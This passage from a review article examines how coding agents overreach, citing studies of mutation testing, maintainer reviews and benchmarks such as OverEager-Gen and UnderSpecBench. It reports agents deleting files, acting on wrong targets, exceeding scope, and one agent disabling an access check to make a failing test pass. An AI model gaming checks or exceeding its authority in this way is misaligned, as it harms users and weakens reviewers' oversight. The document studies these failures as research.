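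But a test written after the fix may fail on the original code, even if the agent never ran it there. The 8.7% is therefore a lower bound on the share of patches with a test that detects the original bug. Running each added test on the original code would give a better estimate.

### Do the tests catch bugs?

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect mistakes introduced into working code. A program makes a small change to the code, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, deleting a statement or altering a number. It then runs the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. If a test that passed on the original code now fails, the tests have caught the mutant. The tests' score is the share of mutants they catch.

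Suppose one test calls `parse_date("")` and checks only that no error occurs, while another checks that the result is `None`. Both run the same lines, so they have the same coverage, but they don't catch the same mutants.

| Change to the developer's fix | Test that checks only for an error | Test that checks for `None` |
|---|---|---|
| Delete both lines | Catches it | Catches it |
| Replace `==` with `!=` | Catches it | Catches it |
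| Return `""` instead of `None` | Misses it | Catches it |

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, describes a more extreme case. GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail in the document manager paperless-ngx. It chose a situation in which the function had nothing to do, and checked that the result was 0 and that both messages were still in the mailbox. These checks still passed when the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`. The reference tests instead had the function mark, delete or move messages, and then checked the mailbox. *SWE Atlas* repeatedly found comprehensive tests whose checks were too weak among the failures of top models.

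Goel and colleagues ran 1,962 mutants of agents' patches from 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table shows the share of mutants that each set of tests caught. "Needed" and "unneeded" describe the code that the mutation changed.

| Tests | All mutants | In needed code | In unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% | – | – |
| Tests the agent added or edited | 68.1% | 73.2% | 31.2% |
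| Task tests | 77.1% | 83.4% | 31.2% |

The agents' tests thus came fairly close to the task tests. They also caught 102 mutants (5.2% of the total) that the task tests missed, counting only tests that the agent added or made stricter. Other existing tests might have caught some of these anyway, so the gain for a project could be smaller.

The comparison with the existing tests is somewhat biased in the agents' favor. The existing tests predate the fix and come only from the files the agent edited. When an agent edits an existing test, the 68.1% also includes mutants that the test would have caught before the edit. If a test gets credit only for mutants that its old version missed, the agents' figure is 58.8%, which is still substantial.

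A more basic limit of mutation testing is that it treats the agent's patch as correct. If the type guard in `parse_date` wrongly returned `None` for a number, a test that expected `None` would still catch mutants of the guard and score well. The sample is also missing 115 of the 387 eligible tasks, mostly from astropy, Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, because they failed an initial check.

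A program can't check documentation, such as a changelog entry, by running it, so someone has to compare it with the code.

### Useful tests and requested tests

A high mutation score shows that a test is useful, but not that the user asked for it or would accept it. The mail tests in *SWE Atlas* were requested but nearly useless. The blog post *Eager Agents* describes the opposite case, in which an agent's additions were good but not all wanted. The agent was asked to add support for a service to an open-source project, and it added 454 lines across ten files, including tests, documentation and a changelog entry. The developer considered the code good. But when the project's maintainers had added three similar services, they had left tests and documentation for later, so the developer made five commits to remove and simplify parts of the agent's work.

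Many projects treat tests as part of the fix. Django's *Submitting contributions* asks for a test with every bug fix and tells reviewers to check that the test fails without the fix. Django also requires contributors who use AI tools to include appropriate tests and documentation. *What Do Contribution Guidelines Say About Software Testing?* (Falcucci, Gomide and Hora, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 52% of contribution guidelines require test cases. In such a project, an agent that left out the test would be doing too little, even if the user's request didn't mention one.

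Adding tests also appears to be normal in practice. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Test changes appeared in 60.1% of those with signs of agent involvement and 59.4% of the others. The rates are close partly because of which projects use agents most. Within the same project, and for changes of similar size, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved.

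One argument against unrequested tests is that someone has to review and maintain them. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that pull requests with tests usually took longer to close. For GitHub Copilot, the median was 24 hours with tests and 5.5 hours without. Those with tests were also much larger, at 323 changed lines compared with 49. Tests typically made up less than half of the changed lines, so the other code changes were probably larger too, and the delay can't be attributed to the tests alone. For most agents, maintainers accepted a similar share of pull requests with and without tests, but for Devin they accepted 44% with tests and 61% without.

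Upkeep is probably the stronger objection. Milanese and colleagues found that pull requests with agent involvement more often added tests but less often modified or deleted them, so a project could accumulate tests that nobody removes. They also cite earlier research showing that design flaws in tests, such as checking several unrelated things at once, are usually there from the first version and rarely disappear later. Their own results don't clearly show that agents' tests have more of these flaws than other tests.

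There is only weak evidence that writing the tests also helps the agent get the fix right. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 solved 359 of 500 tasks whether or not it was asked to write a test file, but used 20% more output tokens when asked. Asking Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files cut its input tokens by 49% and its solved tasks from 317 to 304. The drop in solved tasks isn't statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points.

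In a project where tests are expected, a short test of the requested behaviour seems well justified. The case for anything else in a new test file is weaker, so it would be a mistake to count either all added tests or none of them as overreach.

### A rubric for tests and documentation

Users can avoid the problem by saying what they want. GitHub advises people who assign work to its Copilot cloud agent to state whether there should be unit tests. If the user hasn't said, four questions can help a reviewer decide whether an addition is within scope. The table applies them to the `parse_date` patch, assuming the project follows Django's rules and already tests ordinary dates.

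| Question | Test file (20 lines) | Changelog entry (2 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| **Project convention:** does the project expect this addition for this kind of change? | Yes, a bug fix needs a test | Only if the fix will also go into an already released version |
| **Link to the request:** does it check or describe the requested behaviour? | The check on empty text does, but a check on numbers would concern the type guard | Yes |
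| **Duplication:** does the project already have it? | Checks on ordinary dates would repeat existing tests | No |
| **Upkeep:** will someone have to change it when unrelated code changes? | Not if it checks only results, but more often if it also checks the wording of the log | Hardly ever |

The project's conventions should count most, because they are the best available evidence of what the maintainers want when the request doesn't mention tests or documentation. The addition's connection to the request should count next, since a rule requiring tests doesn't permit tests of unrequested behaviour. Duplication and upkeep matter most when the project has no clear rule.

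By this standard, the check on empty text is within scope but a check on numbers in the same file is not. Goel and colleagues count a new file as one unit, so a study that used the rubric would have to judge each test function separately instead. The two-line changelog entry is unrequested if the fix will appear only in the project's next major version, even though the entry is accurate and needs almost no maintenance. It would be within scope in a project that records every fix in its changelog.

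## How do human reviewers rate extra changes, and can models stand in for them?

Whether a project would welcome a new test, log line or type guard is partly a matter of judgment, so some researchers ask people. The answers depend a good deal on how the researchers ask.

### Designing a rating study

A reviewer can rate the whole patch or each unit. Rating the whole patch is closer to ordinary code review, but the result is hard to interpret. A maintainer might accept the 30-line `parse_date` patch despite the debug log or reject it because of the log, and neither decision would show what they thought of the type guard. Rating the six units separately would show this, but it takes more work and can miss that a patch with ten additions has too many, even if each one is reasonable.

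A study can ask reviewers whether they would accept a patch, or which of two patches for the same task is better. Maintainers accept or reject patches in practice, but some are stricter than others. A strict and a lenient reviewer may still rank two patches the same way, so comparing pairs removes much of the effect of strictness. But the better patch may be one that neither reviewer would merge.

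Researchers also have to decide whether to tell reviewers who or what wrote a patch. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined 654 rejected pull requests and found that distrust of AI-generated code was sometimes the reason for rejection. If reviewers know that an agent wrote a patch, their ratings may reflect that distrust as well as the patch itself. Hiding the author should reduce the problem, although reviewers may still guess from the style.

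Reviewers can be the project's maintainers or experienced programmers from outside it. Outsiders can tell whether a patch is easy to follow, but only someone who knows the project is likely to know whether every fix needs a changelog entry. Maintainers are few and busy, though, so studies that rely on them tend to be small.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two reviewers often disagree about which changes are unnecessary, neither one's ratings are a good standard. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but this can be high even when the ratings carry little information. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 units:

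| | B: required | B: over-editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: required | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: over-editing | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 units. But each of them calls 90% of the units required, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would say "required" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the units and "over-editing" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance, it is

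$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the two reviewers had each labelled half of the units as over-editing and still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. A third reviewer who labelled everything "required" without looking would also agree with reviewer A on 90 units, but kappa would be 0. Correcting for chance matters here because most code units in agents' patches are required. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters. Both measure only consistency, and reviewers can consistently make the same mistake.

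### What maintainers would merge

The most direct evidence on whole patches comes from the maintainer study that Goel and colleagues cite. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, including 265 that had passed the task tests and 31 that had failed. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Without knowing who had written each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave a reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

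The maintainers also reviewed 47 developer patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, the researchers divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the task tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. The estimate that maintainers would reject roughly half of all passing patches already includes the adjustment.

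The adjustment assumes that maintainers would wrongly reject a good agent patch about as often as a developer patch. It could also be slightly too small, because the reviewers may have recognized some developer patches as code already in their project. If that made them more lenient, the true baseline is below 68% and the agents' adjusted rates should be higher.

The 68% also suggests that one maintainer's accept-or-reject verdict is a noisy measure of overreach. The maintainers rated about 85% of the developer patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their rejections probably concerned details. A superfluous check or a leftover log line is the same sort of detail.

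The study also can't show how many patches failed because of overreach. It sorted most rejections into three categories: the patch doesn't solve the problem, it breaks other code, or its code quality is poor. Poor quality includes both verbose code and bad style. Edits to unrelated code count as breaking other code if they cause damage, but harmless ones have no category of their own. A maintainer who objected to the renamed variable in `parse_date` would probably have chosen "code quality", and the results wouldn't distinguish that objection from a complaint about indentation.

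Two further decisions made the review more lenient. The researchers deleted stray debugging files before the review, which removed one kind of extra output. They also told the maintainers to ignore the projects' testing requirements, so nobody could reject a patch for lacking a test. However, the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could have removed whatever the maintainer disliked after the review.

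The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 did much worse than Anthropic's models on code quality. Because models from the same period differed this much, the rejection rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

For newer models, the nearest equivalent is the benchmark FrontierCode. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each, and defined what would make a patch mergeable, including "scope discipline". Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading, which combines tests that the agent can't see with a rubric written by the maintainers. Researchers can therefore apply the maintainers' standards to new models without asking the maintainers to read every patch. But the rubric may not cover an addition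 that nobody expected. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards.

### Do reviewers prefer smaller repairs?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether excess edit distance matches human judgments of repairs. This metric measures how much further a repair departs from the buggy code than the smallest known repair does. Three annotators with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of repairs. In each pair, both repairs fixed the same function and passed its tests. The annotators chose which repair was easier to review and which preserved the original code more faithfully. They didn't see which models had written the repairs or how the repairs had scored, and the researchers balanced the order in which the two appeared.

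| Question | Excess edit distance matches the majority | Added cognitive complexity matches the majority | Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is easier to review? | 94.8% (κ = 0.90) | 72.7% (κ = 0.46) | 0.69 |
| Which is more faithful to the original? | 96.9% (κ = 0.94) | 69.2% (κ = 0.39) | 0.85 |

A repair that changes fewer tokens preserves more of the original almost by definition, so the match on faithfulness is not very surprising. The match on ease of review is more useful, because a longer repair could be clearer. Added cognitive complexity, which counts new branches and nesting, predicted the annotators' choices much less well.

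The percentages leave out pairs that the majority rated a tie or that had no majority. Those for added complexity also leave out pairs in which both repairs had the same score. These exclusions remove some of the close calls, so a study that included them would probably find weaker agreement. The annotators were volunteers from outside the research group whom the researchers knew personally. More importantly, the functions average about ten lines. The result supports using edit distance to rank two repairs of a short function, but it doesn't show how large a repair has to be before a reviewer objects, or whether the ranking would hold for a patch that touches five files.

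The manual check of 100 large repairs addressed the first of these gaps. Besides the 17 valid alternative fixes, the annotator found 79 repairs with unnecessary edits and four unclear cases. Of the 96 clear cases, 82.3% were over-edited, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.5% to 88.6%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. Another annotator might classify some repairs differently, and kappa, which measures agreement between annotators, can't be calculated with only one.

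### Does size predict rejection in real projects?

Real pull requests provide far more decisions than any rating study, and those decisions have consequences, but it is hard to find out why maintainers made them.

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests that five agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Two people classified each pull request, with an agreement (kappa) of about 0.90.

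| Evidence about the rejection | Share of the 353 |
|---|---|
| The change visibly failed, for example in a test or according to a reviewer | 35.7% |
| The reason lay in the workflow, such as a duplicate or an abandoned request | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

None of these categories covers only overreach. If a maintainer closed a request because it changed too much but didn't say so, the request would fall in the last row. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* found that an even larger share of rejections, 67.9%, came without clear feedback from a reviewer.

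Acceptance is hard to interpret too. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests, and 79% had no visible round of feedback or correction. The maintainers may have wanted every change, or they may not have looked closely. Where reviewers did step in, the problem was often missing tests, configuration or a project convention, rather than the core of the change. In at least some of these cases, the agent did too little.

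Another approach is to test whether maintainers merge larger pull requests less often. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people. Maintainers merged 76.8% of agents' requests and 82.8% of people's, but size doesn't explain the gap. The median request changed 90 lines for agents and 88 for people, and agents touched slightly fewer files. In a statistical model of merging, the numbers of files and directories had no significant effect, while each additional commit lowered the odds of merging by about 5%.

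Pham and Ghaleb conclude that maintainers should give agents narrow tasks because larger changes are merged less often. But the number of commits is a poor measure of size. A small pull request can accumulate commits because its reviewer keeps asking for corrections, in which case the extra commits result from problems with the pull request. Their statistical model also didn't include the number of changed lines.

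*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes two studies of change size. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged larger changes less often, and Destefanis and colleagues found the same tendency for every agent they studied. These results are not evidence about unrequested changes, because larger changes may simply come from harder tasks.

Differences between projects complicate the comparison further. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for performance problems. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. If projects with higher acceptance rates also tend to receive smaller pull requests, size will seem to affect acceptance more than it does. In the projects between these extremes, among fixes of the same size, those with a higher share of deletions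 were more likely to be accepted. This is consistent with reviewers disliking surplus code, but the pattern wasn't clear in the other projects.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from reverted changes. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, classified 500 commits that reverted agents' work. The most common reason was unintended side effects and overengineering (22.3%), followed closely by code that didn't work correctly (22.1%). Overreach seems to be a leading reason for undoing agents' changes, although the first category also includes side effects of changes that the user did request. Such reverts appeared in only 2.7% of agents' pull requests, but overreach is probably more common than they suggest, since maintainers may leave surplus code in place if it causes no trouble.

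### Models as reviewers

In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, three in four maintainers said they used AI tools to vet submissions, mostly to summarize a change or look for logic errors (Help Net Security, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026). Models are less reliable at judging whether a change is within scope.

Goel and colleagues asked models to audit the patches they had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each model saw the issue and its finished patch, and had to justify every block of changes or drop it. For a few models no longer available, a closely related model did the audit. The researchers compared the answers with the results of their stronger oracle, which combines the task tests with behavioural probes.

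| | Unneeded | Needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model dropped the unit | 813 | 425 | 1,238 |
| Model kept the unit | 1,478 | 11,013 | 12,491 |
| Total | 2,291 | 11,438 | 13,729 |

The audit's precision, the share of dropped units that were unneeded, is 813 out of 1,238, or 65.7%. Its recall, the share of unneeded units that the models dropped, is 813 out of 2,291, or 35.5%. The audit's labels match the oracle's on 86% of the units, but 77% would match by chance because both label most units as needed, so kappa is only 0.39.

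Still, the models' precision was well above the 17% or so that dropping units at random would give. Their choices also partly reflected what the developers wanted, although the models hadn't seen the developer patch. Among units that the task tests didn't require, the models dropped 40.5% of those that added behaviour missing from the developer patch, but 14.7% of those whose behaviour was also in the patch. They dropped 2.6% of the units that the tests required.

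The low recall may partly come from the instruction, which was to drop only code the model couldn't justify. A model can easily produce a reason for a type guard, such as "handles invalid input". Asking whether the issue requires the guard might give a different answer. A study that used self-audits to count unneeded code would miss nearly two-thirds of it, so self-audits are better suited to suggesting what a reviewer should look at first.

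Using separate models as judges avoids having a model review its own code. To prepare for a study with people, Goel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra label 80 code units as required, over-editing or unsure. They gave both models the issue and the whole patch. The two models' labels matched on 72 units (90%), with a kappa of 0.63.

These two figures imply that the judges would have agreed on about 73% of the units by chance. For that to happen, both judges must have favored the same label, each giving it to at least about 73% of the units. But the researchers had chosen the sample so that half of the units were needed and half unneeded according to the removal method, which reverts each unit and reruns the task tests. Each judge must therefore have disagreed with that method on at least 18 of the 80 units. The judges agree with each other more than they can agree with the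 tests, but these figures don't show whether the judges or the tests are closer to a human reviewer.

How well models agree also depends on what they are judging. The five models that labelled repairs for Zhu and colleagues reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 on added features but only 0.40 on contract drift, a change in what the function returns or does. A judge can easily see an added plot legend in a diff, but has to work out how the code behaves to notice that a function now returns a slightly different result. Busy human reviewers are also most likely to miss this second kind of change.

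Nobody has yet collected the human labels that could settle whether reviewers would remove the same units as the removal method. Goel and colleagues have prepared the 80 units and a procedure. The researchers would label the units themselves, without seeing the removal method's result or which model wrote the patch, but they would see the judges' labels and approve or override them. This saves work, but the researchers acknowledge that people tend to drift toward a suggested answer. Both judges are also among the 18 models in the study, so they may be rating their own code. The researchers plan to report how often they overrule the judges, which would help, but a low rate could mean either that the judges were right or that the researchers went along with them. Having people label some units before seeing any suggestion would separate the two explanations, and including project maintainers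 would show whether the labels match what maintainers want.

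## How can scope be defined when the request is underspecified?

Anyone who labels a change as overreach needs a standard for what the request covered. That standard is fairly easy to set for the `parse_date` issue, which names a function, an input and the correct result. Many requests are vaguer. A request is underspecified if several materially different changes would satisfy it. For example, "clean up the date parser" describes no fault, and "the date parser" could mean one function or a whole file.

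### Five standards that disagree

Researchers can count a change as in scope if the request literally describes it, or they can limit the scope to changes the task can't succeed without. They can also judge scope by what the project's developers did, by the project's conventions, or by what the user would approve on seeing the result.

To compare these ways of defining scope, suppose that `parse_date` contains an unused variable, a badly named variable `d`, and a branch that accepts dates in an old format. The neighbouring `format_date` function is just as untidy. When the developers did this clean-up themselves, they deleted the unused variable and the branch for the old format. The project's rules require descriptive names and a test with every change, limit each clean-up to one function, and forbid removing a feature without warning. The user finds the whole file hard to read and still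 has data in the old format.

| Possible change | Literal words | Need | Developers' change | Project convention | User's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the unused variable | In | Out | In | In | In |
| Rename `d` to `day` | In | Out | Out | In | In |
| Stop accepting the old format | Unclear | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Tidy `format_date` as well | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Add a test for ordinary dates | Out | Out | Out | In | In |

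No two of the five standards give the same set of answers, and all five never agree on any one change. The need standard excludes every change, because no test fails before the clean-up and so no edit is necessary to make one pass.

Two people can usually agree on what the literal wording of a request covers, but defining scope this way excludes edits that nobody would object to, such as updating the files that call a function the user asked to move. Defining scope by what the task needs works well for a bug with a good test, but badly for clean-ups and open-ended features. The developers' own change shows only one acceptable solution, so *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* treats it as a point of comparison, not a target size. Conventions help only where a project has them and the agent can find them.

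The user's approval is closest to what matters, but it is the hardest to observe and depends on when someone asks. A user might like a tidier `format_date` after seeing it, even though they would have said no beforehand to avoid a longer review. Approval afterwards seems good enough for a patch awaiting review, because the user can reject any part of it. It is not good enough for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a password file. A sensible way to combine the five standards is to treat the user's approval as the goal and the other four as evidence about it.

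### Required, permitted and forbidden changes

Sorting changes into three categories works better than dividing them into "in scope" and "out of scope", which forces a verdict even on changes that sensible people disagree about. A change is required if every reasonable reading of the request calls for it, forbidden if no reasonable reading allows it or a rule excludes it, and permitted otherwise. A study can then count forbidden changes as overreach and missing required changes as underreach, and report the number of permitted changes without penalizing them.

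*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* uses a similar scheme for whole files. For each task, a file can be editable, for inspection only, required or protected. In the pilot study, a Codex-based agent attempted 40 tasks in a company's code, once with only the request and once with these roles added. A separate agent assigned the roles from prepared knowledge of the project, not from the expected answers. With the roles, extra edits fell from 56 to 22, omitted edits fell from 62 to 34, and fully acceptable patches rose from nine to 18.

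Some of the remaining failures occurred because the roles were too narrow or left out a file the task needed. A list of permitted files can therefore cause underreach if its author misjudges the task. No second person labeled the patches independently, so the study can't show how often two people would have assigned different roles.

Disagreement between labellers is worth measuring because it shows how much the request left open. Suppose three people label the eight changes in a clean-up patch. They agree that two changes are required, three are permitted and one is forbidden, but disagree on whether the other two are permitted or forbidden. The share of forbidden changes is therefore between 12.5% and 37.5%. A majority vote would produce a single figure, but it would hide the ambiguity in the request.

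Lim and Neo's test, in which the user only asks questions, shows how much the definition of a change can matter. A model judge found that Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in six. A person who checked ten of the verdicts agreed with seven (κ = 0.44). In the other three, the agent had changed only comments, text documents or notes, which the person didn't consider a real change.

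Lim and Neo kept their stricter definition and attributed the disagreement to the person misreading it. By the person's definition, only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts would stand, which would lower the overall rate from 17% to roughly 10%. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the definition clearly affects the result. FixedBench, the test with bugs that were already fixed, set the same limit as this person and allowed agents to add comments and documentation.

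Raters can also disagree about what counts as permission. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents exceed the authority a user gave them, reports 97% agreement between its model judge and a person on that question. Where they differed, the judge had treated information in the context as permission, while the person read the request more narrowly. The paper recommends using several annotators and studying borderline cases.

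### Detailed and lazy instructions

Researchers can also study underspecification by giving agents the same task in more and less detail. CanItEdit, an early example by Cassano and colleagues, paired each task with a detailed instruction and a short "lazy" one, and graded the resulting code with the same hidden tests. In one task, a sudoku program has to check the nine small squares as well as the rows and columns. The detailed instruction names the two functions to change, while the lazy one only asks that the solver and the checker support the squares.

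On average, the detailed instructions raised the share of correct solutions by 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4, for example, went from 52% to 63%. The larger models generally added slightly less unnecessary code, as measured by ExcessCode, with the lazy instructions, even though they had to guess more of what the user wanted. Cassano and colleagues suggest this is because shorter instructions contain less distracting detail. But the differences in ExcessCode are small compared with their margins of error, and the models date from 2023 or early 2024.

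Shortening an instruction can also change what it forbids. In a noughts-and-crosses task, the model has to write a strategy that beats an existing one called `CornerStrategy`. The detailed instruction forbids changes to the game, the general strategy class and `CornerStrategy`. The lazy one forbids only changes to the game, so a model could follow its wording by making `CornerStrategy` play worse. Because both versions have the same tests, a difference in scores could reflect scope as well as detail.

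### Planted traps

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Gen, which generates harmless-looking tasks with planted traps, to measure whether agents stay within a scope they have to infer. The folder clean-up with the old password file is one of these tasks. The benchmark contains 500 tasks covering 24 kinds of overreach, and the study ran about 7,500 trials.

An unauthorized action counts as overeager only if it changes something or reads from a place listed as sensitive. Reading a file from anywhere else is never overeager, even if the task didn't call for it.

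Each trap is a rule that a program can check after the run, such as "the agent deleted the old password file". A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. Before accepting a task, Qu and colleagues check that an agent could finish it without triggering any. They also compare cautious, moderate and overeager scripts for doing the task. The moderate script must trigger every trap that the cautious one does, and the overeager script must trigger every trap that the moderate one does, plus at least one that the cautious one avoids. The only tasks rejected were five duplicates, so this filter had little effect in practice.

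To audit the agent's tool calls, Qu and colleagues translate the intercepted shell commands and the harness's event log into 55 common action types, so they can apply the same rule to any harness. They keep the records, so they can apply a new rule later without rerunning the agent. The audit still misses some things, such as data an agent sends to an unmonitored outside service.

Some traps concern the code itself. In one task, a test of an administration page fails with the message "unauthorized", and the user asks the agent to make the test pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code rewrote the access check to let everyone in, leaving only a comment where the check should have been. The agent explained that the old check had rejected everyone, so some change to it may have been justified, but hardly one that removed the protection altogether.

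Two people also labelled 50 of the runs, and their agreement was fairly good (κ = 0.73). The automatic rules flagged 25 of these runs, and Qu and colleagues count 19 of them as confirmed. The reported totals imply that both people saw overreach in only 14 runs and disagreed about another six. The labellers saw the automatic verdict on each run before giving their own, which probably increased their agreement with it.

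### Stating the scope changes the behaviour

Early in the project, Qu and colleagues noticed that agents behaved differently when the prompt said what they were allowed to do. To measure the effect, they prepared two versions of each of 76 tasks that differed only in whether the prompt contained a "scope of consent" statement. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models. The table shows the share of overeager runs.

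| Model in Claude Code | With the scope statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's summary attributes the rise from 0.0% to 17.1% to Claude Code, but that comparison used GLM-4.6, a model from a different company.

The effect may also be much smaller on a broader set of tasks. The 76 tasks were a hand-picked pilot, and Qu and colleagues describe the result as an upper limit for particularly sensitive cases. In the set of 500, which also varies the wording, files and traps, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 11.8% of tasks with an explicit statement of what was out of scope and 14.4% of those without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The pilot's results also varied between rounds. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 was overeager in 21.1% of tasks in one round and 6.6% in another.

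Still, the pilot points to a dilemma. If the prompt states the scope, the label is easy to defend, but the test then measures whether the agent follows an explicit rule. Instructions to preserve existing code have a similar effect. Leaving the scope out brings the test closer to everyday use, but people can then dispute the label. For example, an agent that deletes an old file when asked to tidy up may have guessed badly without breaking any rule.

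Running both versions of each task shows how far the agent depends on being told the boundary. The boundary can also go in the project's files instead of the prompt. A contribution guide might say, for example, that date formats may not be removed without warning. The label then has a written basis, but the agent still has to look for the rule. Some tasks in the set of 500 have a hint of this kind in the project's introductory file. GLM-4.6 was overeager in 12.2% of them, between the other two rates, but the differences are too small to show whether the hint helped.

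### The same model in different harnesses

In the set of 500, the harness made a larger difference than the scope statement did. The table shows the share of overeager runs for three models that Qu and colleagues tested in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
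| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. OpenHands agents completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Code, so doing less work doesn't explain OpenHands' low rates.

Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking the user before it continues, while the other harnesses are more permissive. But they had switched off confirmation requests for the experiment, so approval prompts can't be the whole explanation. The harnesses' built-in instructions and tools may also play a part. A rate of overreach describes a model in a particular harness, and researchers who change both at once can't tell which was responsible for a difference.

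### What agents do when the boundary is missing

A small evaluation from 2026 shows why tests can't determine the right scope when the request leaves it open. Its single task was to add an "expedite" priority to a program with two queues, one for returns and one for the warehouse. An agent could change either the code for the returns queue or a function that both queues share. One version of the request limited the new priority to returns, another applied it to the whole system, and a third didn't specify.

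When the request stated a boundary, agents chose the right place in all 12 runs. When it didn't, they asked for clarification in five of nine runs and edited the code in the other four. Two of those edits applied the new priority to returns only, and two applied it to both queues. All four passed every test. The tests checked that existing behaviour still worked, but they couldn't check who should get the new priority because nobody had decided that.

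The evaluation's designer chose to treat asking as the correct response. The prompts also told agents to use a clarification tool if they couldn't justify either option. The evaluation had only one task, run three times for each of three combinations of model and harness, which is enough to illustrate the problem but not to estimate how common it is.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied the same problem on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers routine work on software projects and servers, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. It records what the agent does to those systems, so its results concern actions more than patches. Each of its 69 tasks has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 requests. The wordings vary in three ways:

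- how clearly the request states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the target, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" (four levels)
- whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems (two levels)

All 32 wordings of a task share the same starting state and correct action. After each run, a program compares the system's state before and after and checks for two kinds of error, which can occur in the same run. A wrong-target error means the agent acted on something other than the intended object, for example by deleting the wrong branch. An overscope error means it did more than necessary, for example by deleting every old branch when the user meant one.

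Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. Depending on the combination, the agents made at least one of these errors in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's summary gives this range as a share of all runs, but the share of all runs with an error was 27% to 46%, because many runs ended without any action.

A vague target did the most damage. The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted.

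| Result | Exact target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong-target error | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Overscope error | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Part of this decline follows from the design. If "the old one" could refer to four branches and only one counts as correct, a blind guess will be wrong three times in four. It is more telling that agents still acted in 60% of runs with the vaguest target, compared with 71% of those with an exact one. They also weren't noticeably more careful when a mistake could affect shared systems, acting in 64% of those runs and 66% of the others.

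Even when the request specified an exact target, almost a third of the runs in which the agent acted contained an overscope error. In some of these runs, the request was still vague about the action itself. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest necessary action is debatable for a few tasks, and that the benchmark may occasionally count a defensible action as wrong.

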